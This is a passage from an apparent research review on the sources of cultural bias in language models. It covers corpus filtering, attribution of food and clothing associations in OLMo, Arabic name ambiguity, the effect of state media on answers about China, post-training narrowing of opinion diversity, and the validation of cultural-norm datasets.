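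Developers then filter the crawl, and their filters also have cultural effects. A well-known case is C4, a cleaned English corpus of about 365 million documents, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). Its makers dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and found a heavy skew towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. They also found that the word list had removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with about 6% of those in white American English.

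Other developers train a classifier to recognise "quality" from examples of good text, such as Wikipedia and books. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues tested a filter of this kind on articles from American high school newspapers. It tended to score articles higher if they came from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Both audits concern groups within the United States. They measure what a filter removes, not how a model's answers would change if the developers put the text back.

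mC4, the multilingual version of C4, covers 101 languages, but very unevenly. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers, but mC4 contains far less than a thousandth as much Javanese text as English text.

### Food and clothing in OLMo's training data

To trace a model's answers to its training text, researchers need to be able to search that text. OLMo-7B, released in 2024, is one of the few models that allow this, because its developers published its training corpus, Dolma. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, used the model and its corpus to study where its associations with 110 cultures come from. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" and collected 300 continuations per culture for food and 300 for clothing. Another model then identified a total of 2,370 different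 dishes and 1,002 different garments in the continuations.

Their method, MEMOED, decides whether the model produced an item because the corpus ties it to that culture. It first goes through the documents that mention both. For each document, it compares mentions of the culture with mentions of all other cultures:

d = log₂(mentions of this culture / mentions of other cultures)

A document counts as evidence if d is at least 0 (the culture appears at least as often as all the others together) and the culture and the item are close enough for the model to have processed them in one stretch of text. If d is between −1 and 0, the two must appear within two sentences of each other. For example, a page that names Japan three times and other countries four times (d ≈ −0.4) counts only if "Japan" and "miso soup" appear within two sentences of each other.

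MEMOED then calculates a score for each culture, which is the number of documents that count as evidence divided by all documents that mention the item. If one culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the cultures that received the item, Li and colleagues call the item *memorised* for that culture. (They use a simpler rule for items that the model gave to five cultures or fewer.)

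By this test, the model had memorised 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments for at least one culture. It had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. It tended to memorise more items for cultures mentioned in more documents, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

However, memorised items rarely appear in the continuations. On average, they account for 4.1% of the food responses and 0.8% of the clothing responses, with a range for food from none for Trinidad to 42.2% for Mexico. Most responses are items that the model gives for more than half of all cultures, such as chicken, rice, jeans and shirts. These 98 foods and 110 garments make up 79% of the food responses and 91% of the clothing responses. Nearly all of these garments appear in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones.

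The model also attributed items from well-documented cultures to other cultures. For example, it sometimes described South Koreans as wearing kimonos, which it had memorised as Japanese clothing. The more documents there are about a culture's clothing or food, the more often those items appear in answers about other cultures, with correlations of 0.76 for clothing and 0.72 for food.

Part of the link between documents and memorised items is built into the method. MEMOED counts documents that mention a culture, so a culture with many documents will clear the threshold more easily, whatever the model has learned. The evidence is also only correlational, because the test doesn't involve examining the model's internals or retraining it. Still, the correlation fits the frequency explanation and is more detailed than a survey comparison can offer. An independent check supports the labels. Li and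 colleagues asked 257 people born in eight of the countries and living in the United States which items were emblematic of their cultures, and their answers largely agreed with the labels, more closely for clothing than for food.

A memorised item is not obviously the better answer, although Li and colleagues call such items "highly desirable" and the common ones uninformative. The prompt is about what a neighbour is *probably* wearing, and for most people in most countries a shirt and trousers is a safer guess than national dress. A model that put every Japanese neighbour in a kimono would do well on memorisation but badly on representativeness. Researchers would need to know what people in the 110 cultures wear to work out which garments the model should name and how often, and they can't learn that from Dolma.

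### When frequency is not the whole cause

Research on Arabic found that models do not necessarily handle a culture best when it comes up most often in their training text. The CAMeL benchmark, from 2024, showed that models working in Arabic favoured names, dishes and places associated with the West, even where only Arab ones made sense. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) built CAMeL-2, a larger version in both Arabic and English. It has 58,086 Arab and Western items and 367 fill-in-the-gap sentences taken from social media posts.

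One test uses sentences such as "I was in the Arab city of ___ a few days ago". For each pair of one Arab and one Western item, Naous and Xu checked which item the model assigned a higher probability of filling the gap. The share of pairs in which the Western item is more probable should be close to zero. This share was lower in English than in Arabic in nearly all cases, falling to between 15% and 30% for names and places. Food and drink remained a problem in both languages.

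In a second test, the model read a passage with an item already in place and had to pick the item out. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

| | Arab items, in Arabic | Western items, in Arabic | Arab items, in English | Western items, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
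| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |

For places, a gap of 15 points in Arabic shrinks to about one point in English, though the small gap for food is slightly wider in English. The result for places is surprising because the usual explanation would predict more bias in English, since English text has more about the West.

The developers keep the models' training data private, so Naous and Xu instead counted how often each Arab item appears in mC4. Models did best on items with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 mentions. They did worse on the rarest items, as the frequency explanation predicts, but accuracy also fell on items with more than a million mentions, most steeply in Arabic.

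Many of those very common items are also ordinary Arabic words. *Makloube* is a dish of rice and meat, but the word also means "flipped". A count of the word in a corpus therefore includes many sentences that aren't about the dish, and the model has to distinguish the two senses. "Lasagna", written in Arabic letters, has only one meaning. Among the most common Arab place names, large models identified close to 90% of those with a single meaning but barely 70% of those that are also ordinary words. Accuracy was highest for the Comoros, where most place names come from Comorian and have no other meaning in Arabic.

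Persian, Urdu and several other languages also use the Arabic script, which adds to the confusion. The name of the Moroccan town of Ouezzane, for example, is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Tokenization makes the problem worse. The usual method gives each very common word a single token, so a place name that is also a common word gets the same token as the word. Models did worst on these names, and splitting a name into several tokens helped. ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, had an especially large Arabic vocabulary and showed the problem most clearly.

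The English results act as a partial control. The places and passages are the same in both languages, but the names lose their double meanings in English, and most of the gap disappears. General weakness in Arabic can't explain the gap either, because the same models find Western places in Arabic text very well. But Naous and Xu did not vary the ambiguity of a name while holding everything else fixed, and mC4 may differ from the models' actual training data. Still, they have good evidence that part of the apparent preference for the West in Arabic comes from misreading ambiguous names. Adding more Arabic text of the same kind would not remove this part.

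It is less clear whether the explanation holds for other languages. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to nine Asian languages, including Hindi, Korean and Urdu. Four models gave the Western item the higher probability in 30–40% of cases, even where it did not fit the context. Guessing would give about 50%, so the models do use the context, but only weakly. Several of these languages share their scripts with few or no others, so one of the explanations for Arabic cannot apply to them.

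### Answers about China in two languages

The best evidence that training text changes a model's answers comes from politics, where researchers can identify who wrote the text. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies of how favourably models describe governments. This is a different subject from wedding customs, but the proposed mechanism is the same: some authors write far more of the training text than others, and the model's answers shift towards what those authors wrote.

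Waight and colleagues first searched for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus. They matched runs of five words and found that 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the total, overlapped with news that the state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Up to 24% of documents that mention political leaders or institutions matched, so text that makes up a small share of the whole corpus can be a large share of the training text on one subject.

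The commercial models' training data isn't public, so the team tested the models indirectly. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media and checked whether it supplied the rest. The models did so 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. A model is very unlikely to guess an odd phrase word for word without having seen it, so this is good evidence that the training data included the text, but it doesn't show how much of it was there.

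To test for a causal effect, the team continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023, on state media and compared its answers about Chinese leaders and institutions with the original model's. If the extra text had made no difference, each model would have given the more favourable answer about half the time. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems, whose tokens overlap with Chinese ones.

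Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, this experiment can show causation, which a search of the corpus cannot. It is less informative about the size of the effect in a commercial product. Llama was trained on the 6,400 documents together at the end of its training, while a commercial model's training data has state media scattered among billions of other pages, and the model then goes through post-training. But a commercial model may also be trained on many more such documents, since 6,400 is only about 0.2% of the matching documents in CulturaX.

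The remaining studies tested commercial models for the same effect. The team asked the same questions about China in Chinese and in English. Nine annotators, who weren't told the language of each answer, judged the Chinese one more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions, and with questions about Russia and North Korea in those countries' languages. Across 37 countries, models' answers favoured the government more in the local language than in English if the country's press was less free, and differed little where the press was freest. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

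Other groups have also found that models give more pro-China answers in Chinese. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found that all 11 models it tested were more pro-China in Mandarin than in English, wherever their developers were based. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that also read images, and found framing in line with the Chinese state in 16% of answers to Chinese prompts and 6% of answers to English ones. Every model it tested shifted in the same direction by a similar amount.

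These audits are correlational. Asking one model the same question in Chinese and English rules out differences between models, but text in the two languages differs in more than its share of state media. People in China who support their government also write in Chinese, and a developer may use different post-training examples for each language. In the comparison of 37 countries, those with a controlled press may also be poorer or have less text online. The Llama experiment makes state media a credible cause of the gap but doesn't measure how much of the gap state media explains.

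*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested answers about Taiwan's sovereignty and found that DeepSeek Chat, a Chinese model, was 40 percentage points more biased towards Beijing's position in English than in Chinese. From the mix of text in each language, one would expect the opposite. The paper suggests that the developer may have deliberately tuned the English answers, but describes this as speculation.

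### Chinese developers and closed corpora

Chinese-developed models also land on the self-expression side of the cultural map. This is a serious problem for the idea that a model inherits the values of its developer's country, but a smaller one for the idea that it inherits them from its training text, because a Chinese developer can train on the same English web pages as an American one. Even some open Chinese corpora, such as the Chinese part of OSCAR, come from Common Crawl. The models' positions on the map are also based on questions in English, which would tend to bring out whatever the models had learned from English text.

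However, this defence fits any result as long as nobody knows what text the models were trained on, and the developers of Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT and Claude don't publish their corpora. Post-training may also explain the results. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training and found that preferences between countries mostly appeared afterwards.

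Their figures for the models before post-training nevertheless hint at an effect of the training text. The models had to say which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented dispute, and all seven favoured China more when the scenario was in Chinese than in English. The shifts were small, averaging 0.32 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of choosing China by about 1.4. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only once in 64 times. Two of the models are doubtful, because one hardly ever gave a usable answer and another may already have had some post-training. The other five still agree, but that would happen by chance once in 16 times. Bladon and Bent also had the Chinese scenarios written in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. This may have prompted the models to continue as Xinhua would, which would itself be an effect of the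 training text.

A direct test would train several models from scratch, varying only how much of the training text comes from or describes country X, and then ask each model about weddings there. Outsiders can run this test on small models with open corpora like Dolma. Only the developers could run it for the assistants that most people use, and they have not even published how many of the passages about weddings in their training text mention X.

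## Experiments on what later training does to cultural range

Post-training is easier to study from outside because several developers release a model both before and after it. Researchers can ask both versions the same questions and see what the later training changed. They can also train a released model further themselves. Four studies from 2026 used one or both methods, and all found that later training narrowed the range of opinions or countries in models' answers. Later training also made some models better at predicting how people in a named country answer surveys.

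### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If one company's model gives more varied answers about weddings than another's, the cause could be the training text, the model's size, how it splits words into tokens, or the post-training, and the comparison can't separate them. Rystrøm and colleagues faced this problem when the link between language skills and cultural match varied from one model family to another.

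Two versions of the same model share their architecture and pretraining text, so a difference between their outputs comes from the later training or from the prompts. A pretrained model continues text and is poor at following instructions, so researchers give it an unfinished sentence or form to complete, while they give the post-trained assistant an ordinary request. Some of the difference in outputs may therefore come from the prompts. Comparing two post-trained versions avoids this problem because both can take the same prompt.

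### How much disagreement survives

Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had language models play real respondents to the World Values Survey from 12 countries. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, including age, religion, trust in others and broad outlook, and asked for that person's answer to one of six questions. The test covered 10,000 pairs of respondent and question. Accuracy is the share of answers that matched the respondent's own. The *dispersion ratio* shows whether the model's answers vary as much as people's do:

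σᵣ = σ_model / σ_human

σ_human is the standard deviation of the real answers to one question in one country, and σ_model is the standard deviation of the model's answers for the same respondents. Ziaei averages the ratio σ_model/σ_human over countries and questions. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as spread out as people's, and a ratio above 1 means that they are more spread out. A ratio of 0 means that the model gives everyone the same answer.

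Ziaei followed one model, Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 70B, through its later training. The research institute AI2 post-trained the model in stages, producing a series of versions called Tulu 3.

| Stage | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio | Ratio in WEIRD countries | Ratio elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
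| Training on preferences | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Training on tasks with checkable answers | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |

Nearly all of the change came from fine-tuning on example answers, which lowered the ratio by 0.63 and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. The same stage introduced a gap between WEIRD countries and the rest. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a smaller Llama model. Fine-tuning on examples set its stances on topics such as abortion, and later training on preferences hardly changed them.

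Always giving each question's most common answer would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any version in the table. The pretrained model's wide spread therefore does not mean that it understood these populations well, and some of the lost spread was probably noise. But the fit to the real distributions also got worse, with the average Wasserstein distance rising from 0.52 to 0.71. The size of the fall in spread is less certain than its direction, because this is the only step in the table where Ziaei had to change the prompt, from a fill-in form to a chat message.

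### Why the majority answer wins

Take again the case in which 60% of adults in country X approve of the double refusal and 40% do not. A model has to guess each adult's answer and knows nothing else about them. Here is how three ways of guessing would score:

| Guess | Correct | Dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Always "approve" | 60% | 0 |
| "Approve" for a random 60% of people | 52% | 1 |
| Toss a coin for each person | 50% | 1.02 |

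The second model reproduces the population's 60/40 split exactly, but it is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. If a share p of people hold the majority view, always giving that view is more accurate than matching the split by (1 − p)(2p − 1), which is 8 points here. A developer who picks models by accuracy will therefore choose the one that never gives the minority view. The dispersion ratio isn't enough by itself either, because a model that picked between the two views by coin toss would keep all the spread.

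Ziaei saw this trade after training models on WVS answers to 15 other questions and testing them again on the original six:

| Model and further training | Accuracy | Dispersion ratio | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B, preferences | 49.7% → 57.9% | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.69 → 0.55 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, example answers | 38.4% → 52.9% | 0.73 → 0.68 | 1.01 → 0.89 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, preferences | 38.4% → 53.0% | 0.73 → 0.62 | 1.01 → 0.73 |

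Accuracy rose by 8.2 to 14.6 points and the dispersion ratio fell by 0.05 to 0.14. The prompts stayed the same, so these changes are easier to attribute to training than the earlier fall of 0.63.

Training on preferences reduced spread more than training on examples did, which the arithmetic of the method may explain. If 60% of the example answers are "approve" and 40% are not, a model that fits them perfectly gives "approve" a probability of 60%. The preference method that Ziaei used, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), instead pairs each respondent's answer with a different answer from someone else and trains the model to favour the first. With the same 60/40 split, "approve" would win 60% of those pairs. A model that fitted them perfectly would multiply its starting odds of "approve" by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), where β controls how closely the method holds the model to its starting point.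 Ziaei set β to 0.05, which makes the multiplier 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. Real training stops well short of a perfect fit, but it moves the odds in the same direction.

Ziaei tried to restore the spread by rewarding Qwen for each answer in proportion to how many people in the country had given it, but this narrowed the spread instead, and the ratio dropped to 0.21. In X, "approve" would earn the full reward and "don't approve" two-thirds of it, so the model would still earn the most by answering "approve" every time.

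Ziaei took each model's single most likely answer. Sampling at temperature 1 instead did not restore the minority answers. It changed only 3.7% of Tulu's answers and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51, because the survey-trained model had become nearly certain of its answers.

The losses were uneven, with Tulu's ratio at 0.87 for Britain and 0.11 for Nigeria after survey training. A 60-word description can't capture everything about a person, and Ziaei estimates that guessing the average answer of people with the same description would give a ratio of about 0.35 in Britain and 0.31 in Nigeria. Tulu therefore lost differences among Nigerians that the descriptions could have revealed. On this estimate, its British answers vary far more than the descriptions justify, so some of that variation may be noise.

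The harm from giving nearly everyone the same answer depends on the question. Almost everyone says that family is important in their life, and models that gave nearly everyone that answer were right in 88–90% of cases. But when Ziaei asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the survey-trained Tulu chose "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, including Kenyans, whose real answers averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Most people would want an assistant to give that answer as advice, but it is wrong as an estimate of what Kenyans told the survey. A campaign against domestic violence that relied on it would not know where opinion needed to change.

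### Flattening across countries

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested whether survey training also makes a model's answers for different countries more alike. They had six open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters answer 31 WVS items as respondents from 14 countries. They then fine-tuned each model on the answers of 20 other respondents per country, selected so that their answers varied.

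To measure *diversity*, they compared a model's answers for pairs of simulated people from different countries. On a question with k ordered options, the difference between two answers is the number of steps between them, divided by k − 1. On other questions, the difference is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. The diversity score is the average difference multiplied by 100. Their *alignment* score uses the same scale to measure how close each simulated answer is to the real respondent's.

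Real respondents had a diversity score of 37.9. The six models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before fine-tuning and below 11 afterwards, while their alignment scores rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points. One version of Gemma 2 ended at 0.5, so it gave almost the same answers for a Nigerian and a New Zealander. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data did not prevent the fall in diversity, so respondents from those two countries probably did not cause it.

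The human score reflects disagreement within countries as well as differences between them. If two countries both split 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, a random person from one will disagree with a random person from the other 48% of the time, even though the countries are identical. A model could therefore lose diversity because its answers vary less within countries, less between them, or both. The number of different answers per question suggests that the tuned models lost both kinds of variation. People gave an average of 3.61, while the models gave 2.1 to 2.7 before tuning and 1.1 to 1.7 after.

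Zhang and colleagues attribute the gains in alignment to anchoring on the majority. Nine of the 12 tuned models picked the most common human answer more often than people did. But this can't be the full explanation, because nearly all the tuned models answered "not very much" every time they were asked how much they trust people of another nationality, while 53.8% of human respondents said "somewhat". Zhang and colleagues suggest that this cautious option covers the nearby answers. However, when more than half of people choose one option, that option has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers, so "somewhat" would have scored better on their measure.

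They also propose a mechanism inside the models. Neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions that use only a few independent directions of internal variation, a tendency called *low-rank bias*. They hypothesize that pretraining has already shaped most of a model's internal space, so fine-tuning has to fit what it teaches about culture into the small part that remains and loses the less prominent distinctions. To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question, before and after tuning. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original model's top 100 neurons were still in the top 100 after tuning, and the new activity covered a smaller space.

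This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it. The number of active neurons is only a stand-in for rank, and a model that has learned to give everyone the same answer may use fewer neurons as a result. Zhang and colleagues present the analysis as an interpretation, not as proof of a cause. The arithmetic of the 60/40 question explains at least part of the flattening without assuming any limit on the model's internal space.

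Zhang and colleagues found a trade-off between alignment and diversity in all six models when they compared each one before and after tuning. Comparing only the tuned models would not have revealed it, because alignment and diversity were not significantly correlated among them.

### Taking the other side on request

A narrow default would matter less if users could override it. For example, someone whose assistant favours individual choice could ask for advice that puts the family first. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models can still follow such requests after one-sided training.

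The researchers used an existing set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas, each with two reasonable answers at opposite ends of a cultural dimension. In one, the choice is between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open, which reflects how comfortable people are with uncertainty. For each of six dimensions, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end. They then gave every copy three tests on new dilemmas. In the first, the copy answered without guidance. In the second, it was told to follow one side, and in the third, it was asked to identify which answer fitted that side. A copy passed the second or third test on a dilemma only if it succeeded for both sides.

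Here are the results for Llama 3.1, averaged over the 12 copies:

| | Before training | After one-sided training | After learning to identify sides again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identifies the answer for either side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After one-sided training, the copies almost always chose the trained side, even when told to follow the other. For the last column, Dierking and colleagues then trained these copies only to identify which answer fits which side. This restored their ability to follow instructions but left most of their default preference for the trained side. The one-sided training had therefore made the other side hard to elicit without permanently erasing it. However, the practice prompts resembled the test prompts, which may explain some of the recovery.

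The collapse was also much milder outside multiple choice. When the trained copies of Llama wrote free answers supporting the side they had not been trained on, another model rated their support on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full support. The average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so they still argued for the requested side, but less firmly. On political questions from American polls, the share on which the model could follow either side fell from 46% to 31%. This loss was smaller, but the model had started with a strong liberal lean and was already hard to steer.

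Including some disagreement in the training data did not protect the minority view. Dierking and colleagues trained further copies on preference labels that favoured one side in 75% of dilemmas and the other in 25%. At the strongest setting, these copies gave the majority's side by default in 93% of dilemmas, about as often as copies trained on unanimous labels. With a 55/45 split, the figure was still 70%.

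These experiments isolate one pressure, while commercial post-training combines many, including helpfulness and safety, so the fall to 0.9% is not an estimate for any product. Popular preference datasets may rarely contrast one cultural value with another, which would explain why *Value Drifts* found so little change during preference training. Recent commercial models can still change their answers on request, as GPT-5 did when Liu and colleagues named a country.

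### Japan as the default example

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, examined which countries language models mention when the user names none. They wrote 1,320 questions, such as what values shape family life or what traditional dances exist, and told the models to choose the place themselves. They put the questions to eight models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, in 24 languages.

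Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official. This share ranged from 43% for Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. Among the remaining countries, Japan was the most common in five models and the United States in two, while Japan and the United States tied in Gemini. Across all models and languages, Japan came up 13,261 times, the United States 9,518 times and India 3,940 times.

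The totals somewhat overstate Japan's lead, because they include 2,893 mentions of Japan in response to English questions but exclude mentions of the United States in English, which is spoken there. Leaving out the English and Japanese questions makes the comparison equal and reduces Japan's lead to 10,368 mentions against 8,782. Japan then comes first in 11 of the 22 remaining languages and the United States in the other 11. It would be fairer to say that the models share a preference for both countries than for Japan alone.

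Japan is not a Western country, and India and China came up more often than France, the leading European country, so "Western bias" describes this pattern poorly. The leading countries also change with the subject. The United States led on geography and the economy, South Korea came third on media and entertainment, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. *Location Not Found* (2026) reports a similar split on questions whose answers depend on the country. Models often gave answers that fit the United States when asked about government and infrastructure, scoring 0.23 to 0.30 on the paper's measure of American default. They seldom did so for leisure and culture, where the score was 0.07 and answers more often fit the most populous countries that use the language of the question.

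The cultures a model uses in its examples can also differ from the values its answers express. It might use Japan to illustrate family life but describe it as a foreign guidebook would, or give a Japanese user the same individualist advice as everyone else. Comparing the model's answers with survey data would detect the second problem, but counting the countries it mentions would detect neither. The label "Western bias" covers all of these patterns, although they may have different causes and need different remedies.

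Post-training seems to make models favour the countries they already name most often. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight pretrained models with their post-trained versions, using only English questions. They scored how evenly each model spread its answers across countries, with 1 being perfectly even. The score fell for seven models, for example from 0.78 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 8B, and rose slightly for Gemma 2 9B. Most post-trained models named more countries than before (174 instead of 109 for Llama), but they also named the United States and Japan more often.

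For OLMo, whose developers release versions from intermediate stages of training, most of the concentration appeared after fine-tuning on example answers. In OLMo 2 7B, the evenness score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 at that stage, then rose to 0.64. Ziaei's results for Tulu show the same timing, but in both comparisons the prompt also changed at that point. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not examine the example answers, so it is unknown whether these mention Japan unusually often or only teach models to give the most typical answer. Pretraining still has some influence, because models named more countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84).

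### What later training improves

Despite the loss of spread, survey training brought models closer to real populations overall. In all three of Ziaei's runs on example answers or preferences, the Wasserstein distance to the human distributions fell, by as much as 0.28 for Qwen. A model whose answers vary widely around the wrong point can represent a country less accurately than one whose answers vary less around the right point. Accuracy and spread can also improve together, at least on a question where the model starts far off. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, Qwen matched 9.9% of respondents before survey training and 60.6% after training on example answers, and its dispersion ratio rose from 0.68 to 0.75.

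Users also sometimes need a narrow answer. If 95% of people in X recognise the double refusal as the rule, an assistant that states the rule every time is more useful to a visitor than one that denies it in 5% of conversations. The narrowing does more harm when a researcher uses the model to simulate a population, or when a user wants to know how much people disagree.

Changing how a model is asked for answers can recover some of the lost spread. Ziaei told GPT-4o to state the percentage of people who would choose each answer, then drew answers from those percentages. The dispersion ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, above the human level, but the distance to the real distributions fell from 0.63 to 0.57. Accuracy dropped by about 12 points, though some drop is expected when a model reproduces a split in people's answers.

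Developers could also change the goal of the training. Dierking and colleagues propose a method in which the developer sets a target for how often each view should appear and penalises the model for departing from it, while still rewarding better answers. In two small trials, the method moved the model's mix of views closer to the target. The developer still needs a source for the target, and the WVS can provide it for many questions about religion or family, but not for table manners.

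## How datasets of cultural norms are checked

National surveys rarely cover customs such as table manners or gifts, so developers who need data on these customs turn to datasets of cultural norms. Many builders of these datasets collect candidate norms, or have a language model write them, and then ask validators from the country in question whether each norm is right. They drop the rejected norms, publish the rest under the country's name, and report how often the validators agreed. The meaning of "validated" therefore depends on what the builders asked, whom they asked and how many objections it took to drop a norm.

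### One norm's way through the pipeline

*Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024), by Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues, introduces CASA, which tests whether models that shop or browse forums for a user notice when a request breaks a local custom. In one request, the user wants a loudly ticking clock for a friend in China who has just had a baby. People there consider a clock an unlucky gift because they associate giving one with a phrase about "sending off to the end".

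GPT-4o wrote 60 pairs of a request and a cultural norm for each of 17 countries. GPT-4o and a second model, Claude 3 Opus, checked the pairs, and the researchers then compared the remaining ones with the top Google results. Next, three native speakers from each country marked each remaining norm as correct, incorrect or unsure. The researchers removed a norm if at least two of the three speakers marked it incorrect. Of the 1,020 pairs, 618 remained after all the checks.

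Native speakers checked the norms last, so they could remove a false norm but not add a missing one. If GPT-4o left out an Ethiopian wedding custom, for example, no Ethiopian could add it. The rule for dropping norms also keeps some that nobody has confirmed, such as a norm with one "incorrect" and two "unsure" labels. A rule that required two "correct" labels would remove it.

Qiu and colleagues also removed norms that people within a country disagree on substantially, because a national label hides such differences. This makes the remaining entries safer to use, but it also raises the agreement figure without any change in people's views. Suppose a list for country X has 60 norms that everyone accepts and 40 that split the country in half. Two random adults would agree on all of the first group and, on average, half of the second, or 80 of the 100 norms. If the builders remove the 40 disputed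 norms first, the same two adults agree on all 60 that remain.

### What the validators had to judge

Other dataset builders asked their validators different questions. *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (Dey, Khanter and colleagues, 2025) presents CulturalPersonas, which tests whether models express personality as people in six countries do. Its 3,000 questions build on norms that GPT-4o drew from academic articles, ten for each country. For *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), Tonga, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write if-then statements about daily life in five countries and joined them into a knowledge graph, a network in which one action leads to the next. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset containing norms that Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro identified in 15-second clips from American and Chinese television shows.

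Two datasets that cover many more countries take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website about customs around the world. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) uses 2,633 very short stories about etiquette in 75 countries to test whether models can judge if a character behaved acceptably. *CultureForest* (2026) contains 5,378 scenarios from 53 countries and regions.

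| Dataset | Panel | Recruitment rule | Question | Rule for dropping items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalPersonas, Dey and colleagues | 2 per country | Students born and raised there | Is the norm culturally representative? | None described; 60 norms written, 60 in the final set |
| Knowledge graph, Tonga and colleagues | 2 per country | Native speakers with native parents and ten years' residence | Is the statement sound, and is it specific to this country? | None described; ratings reported as percentages |
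| VideoNorms, Varimalla and colleagues | 3 per country | Raised with one language, "monocultural" by their own account | Is each part of the model's description right? If not, correct it | Keep if all three agree; send 2–1 splits to two more people and keep if four of five agree |
| CASA, Qiu and colleagues | 3 per country | Native speakers with a common local surname | Is this the norm in the country? | Drop if two say "incorrect" |
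| NormAd, Rao and colleagues | 3 per story, for 300 stories | Crowd workers from the US, Mexico and India | Do the story, rule and answer fit the source text and each other? | None described for the crowd workers' ratings |
| *CultureForest* | 3 per pair of norm and answer | "Human experts" | Does the answer comply with the norm supplied? | None described; compliance reported as percentages |

Of the six questions, CASA's comes closest to testing whether people recognise a rule. The CulturalPersonas question is vaguer because it uses the word "representative". One student might accept the double refusal as representative because most families practise it, and another because it distinguishes X from its neighbours. Their labels would match even though they had interpreted the word differently.

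The ratings of the knowledge graph depended heavily on which question the evaluators were asked. Two evaluators per country judged whether each if-then link made sense and, separately, whether the statement was specific to the country or held more widely. For England, they judged the link sound in 96.6% of ratings, but the statement specific to England in only 40.0%. Most of the other 60% are not errors, because people in England share much of their daily life with people elsewhere, and a statement can be accurate about England without being specific to it. Similarly, a statement that guests in country X refuse an offer twice would fail the second question if guests in the next country do the same. The evaluators saw 2,943 of the 54,072 statements, or about 5%, so their ratings indicate the quality of the graph as a whole but do not establish whether any particular entry outside the sample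 is accurate.

CulturalPersonas was also only partly checked. The students checked all ten norms for their country, but only 10 of the 100 scenarios and 50 of the 500 questions that GPT-4o had generated from those norms.

### Checking a dataset against its source

In one NormAd story set in Egypt, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show he enjoyed the meal. The expected answer is that this was not acceptable, because the story's rule is to leave a little food as a sign of abundance.

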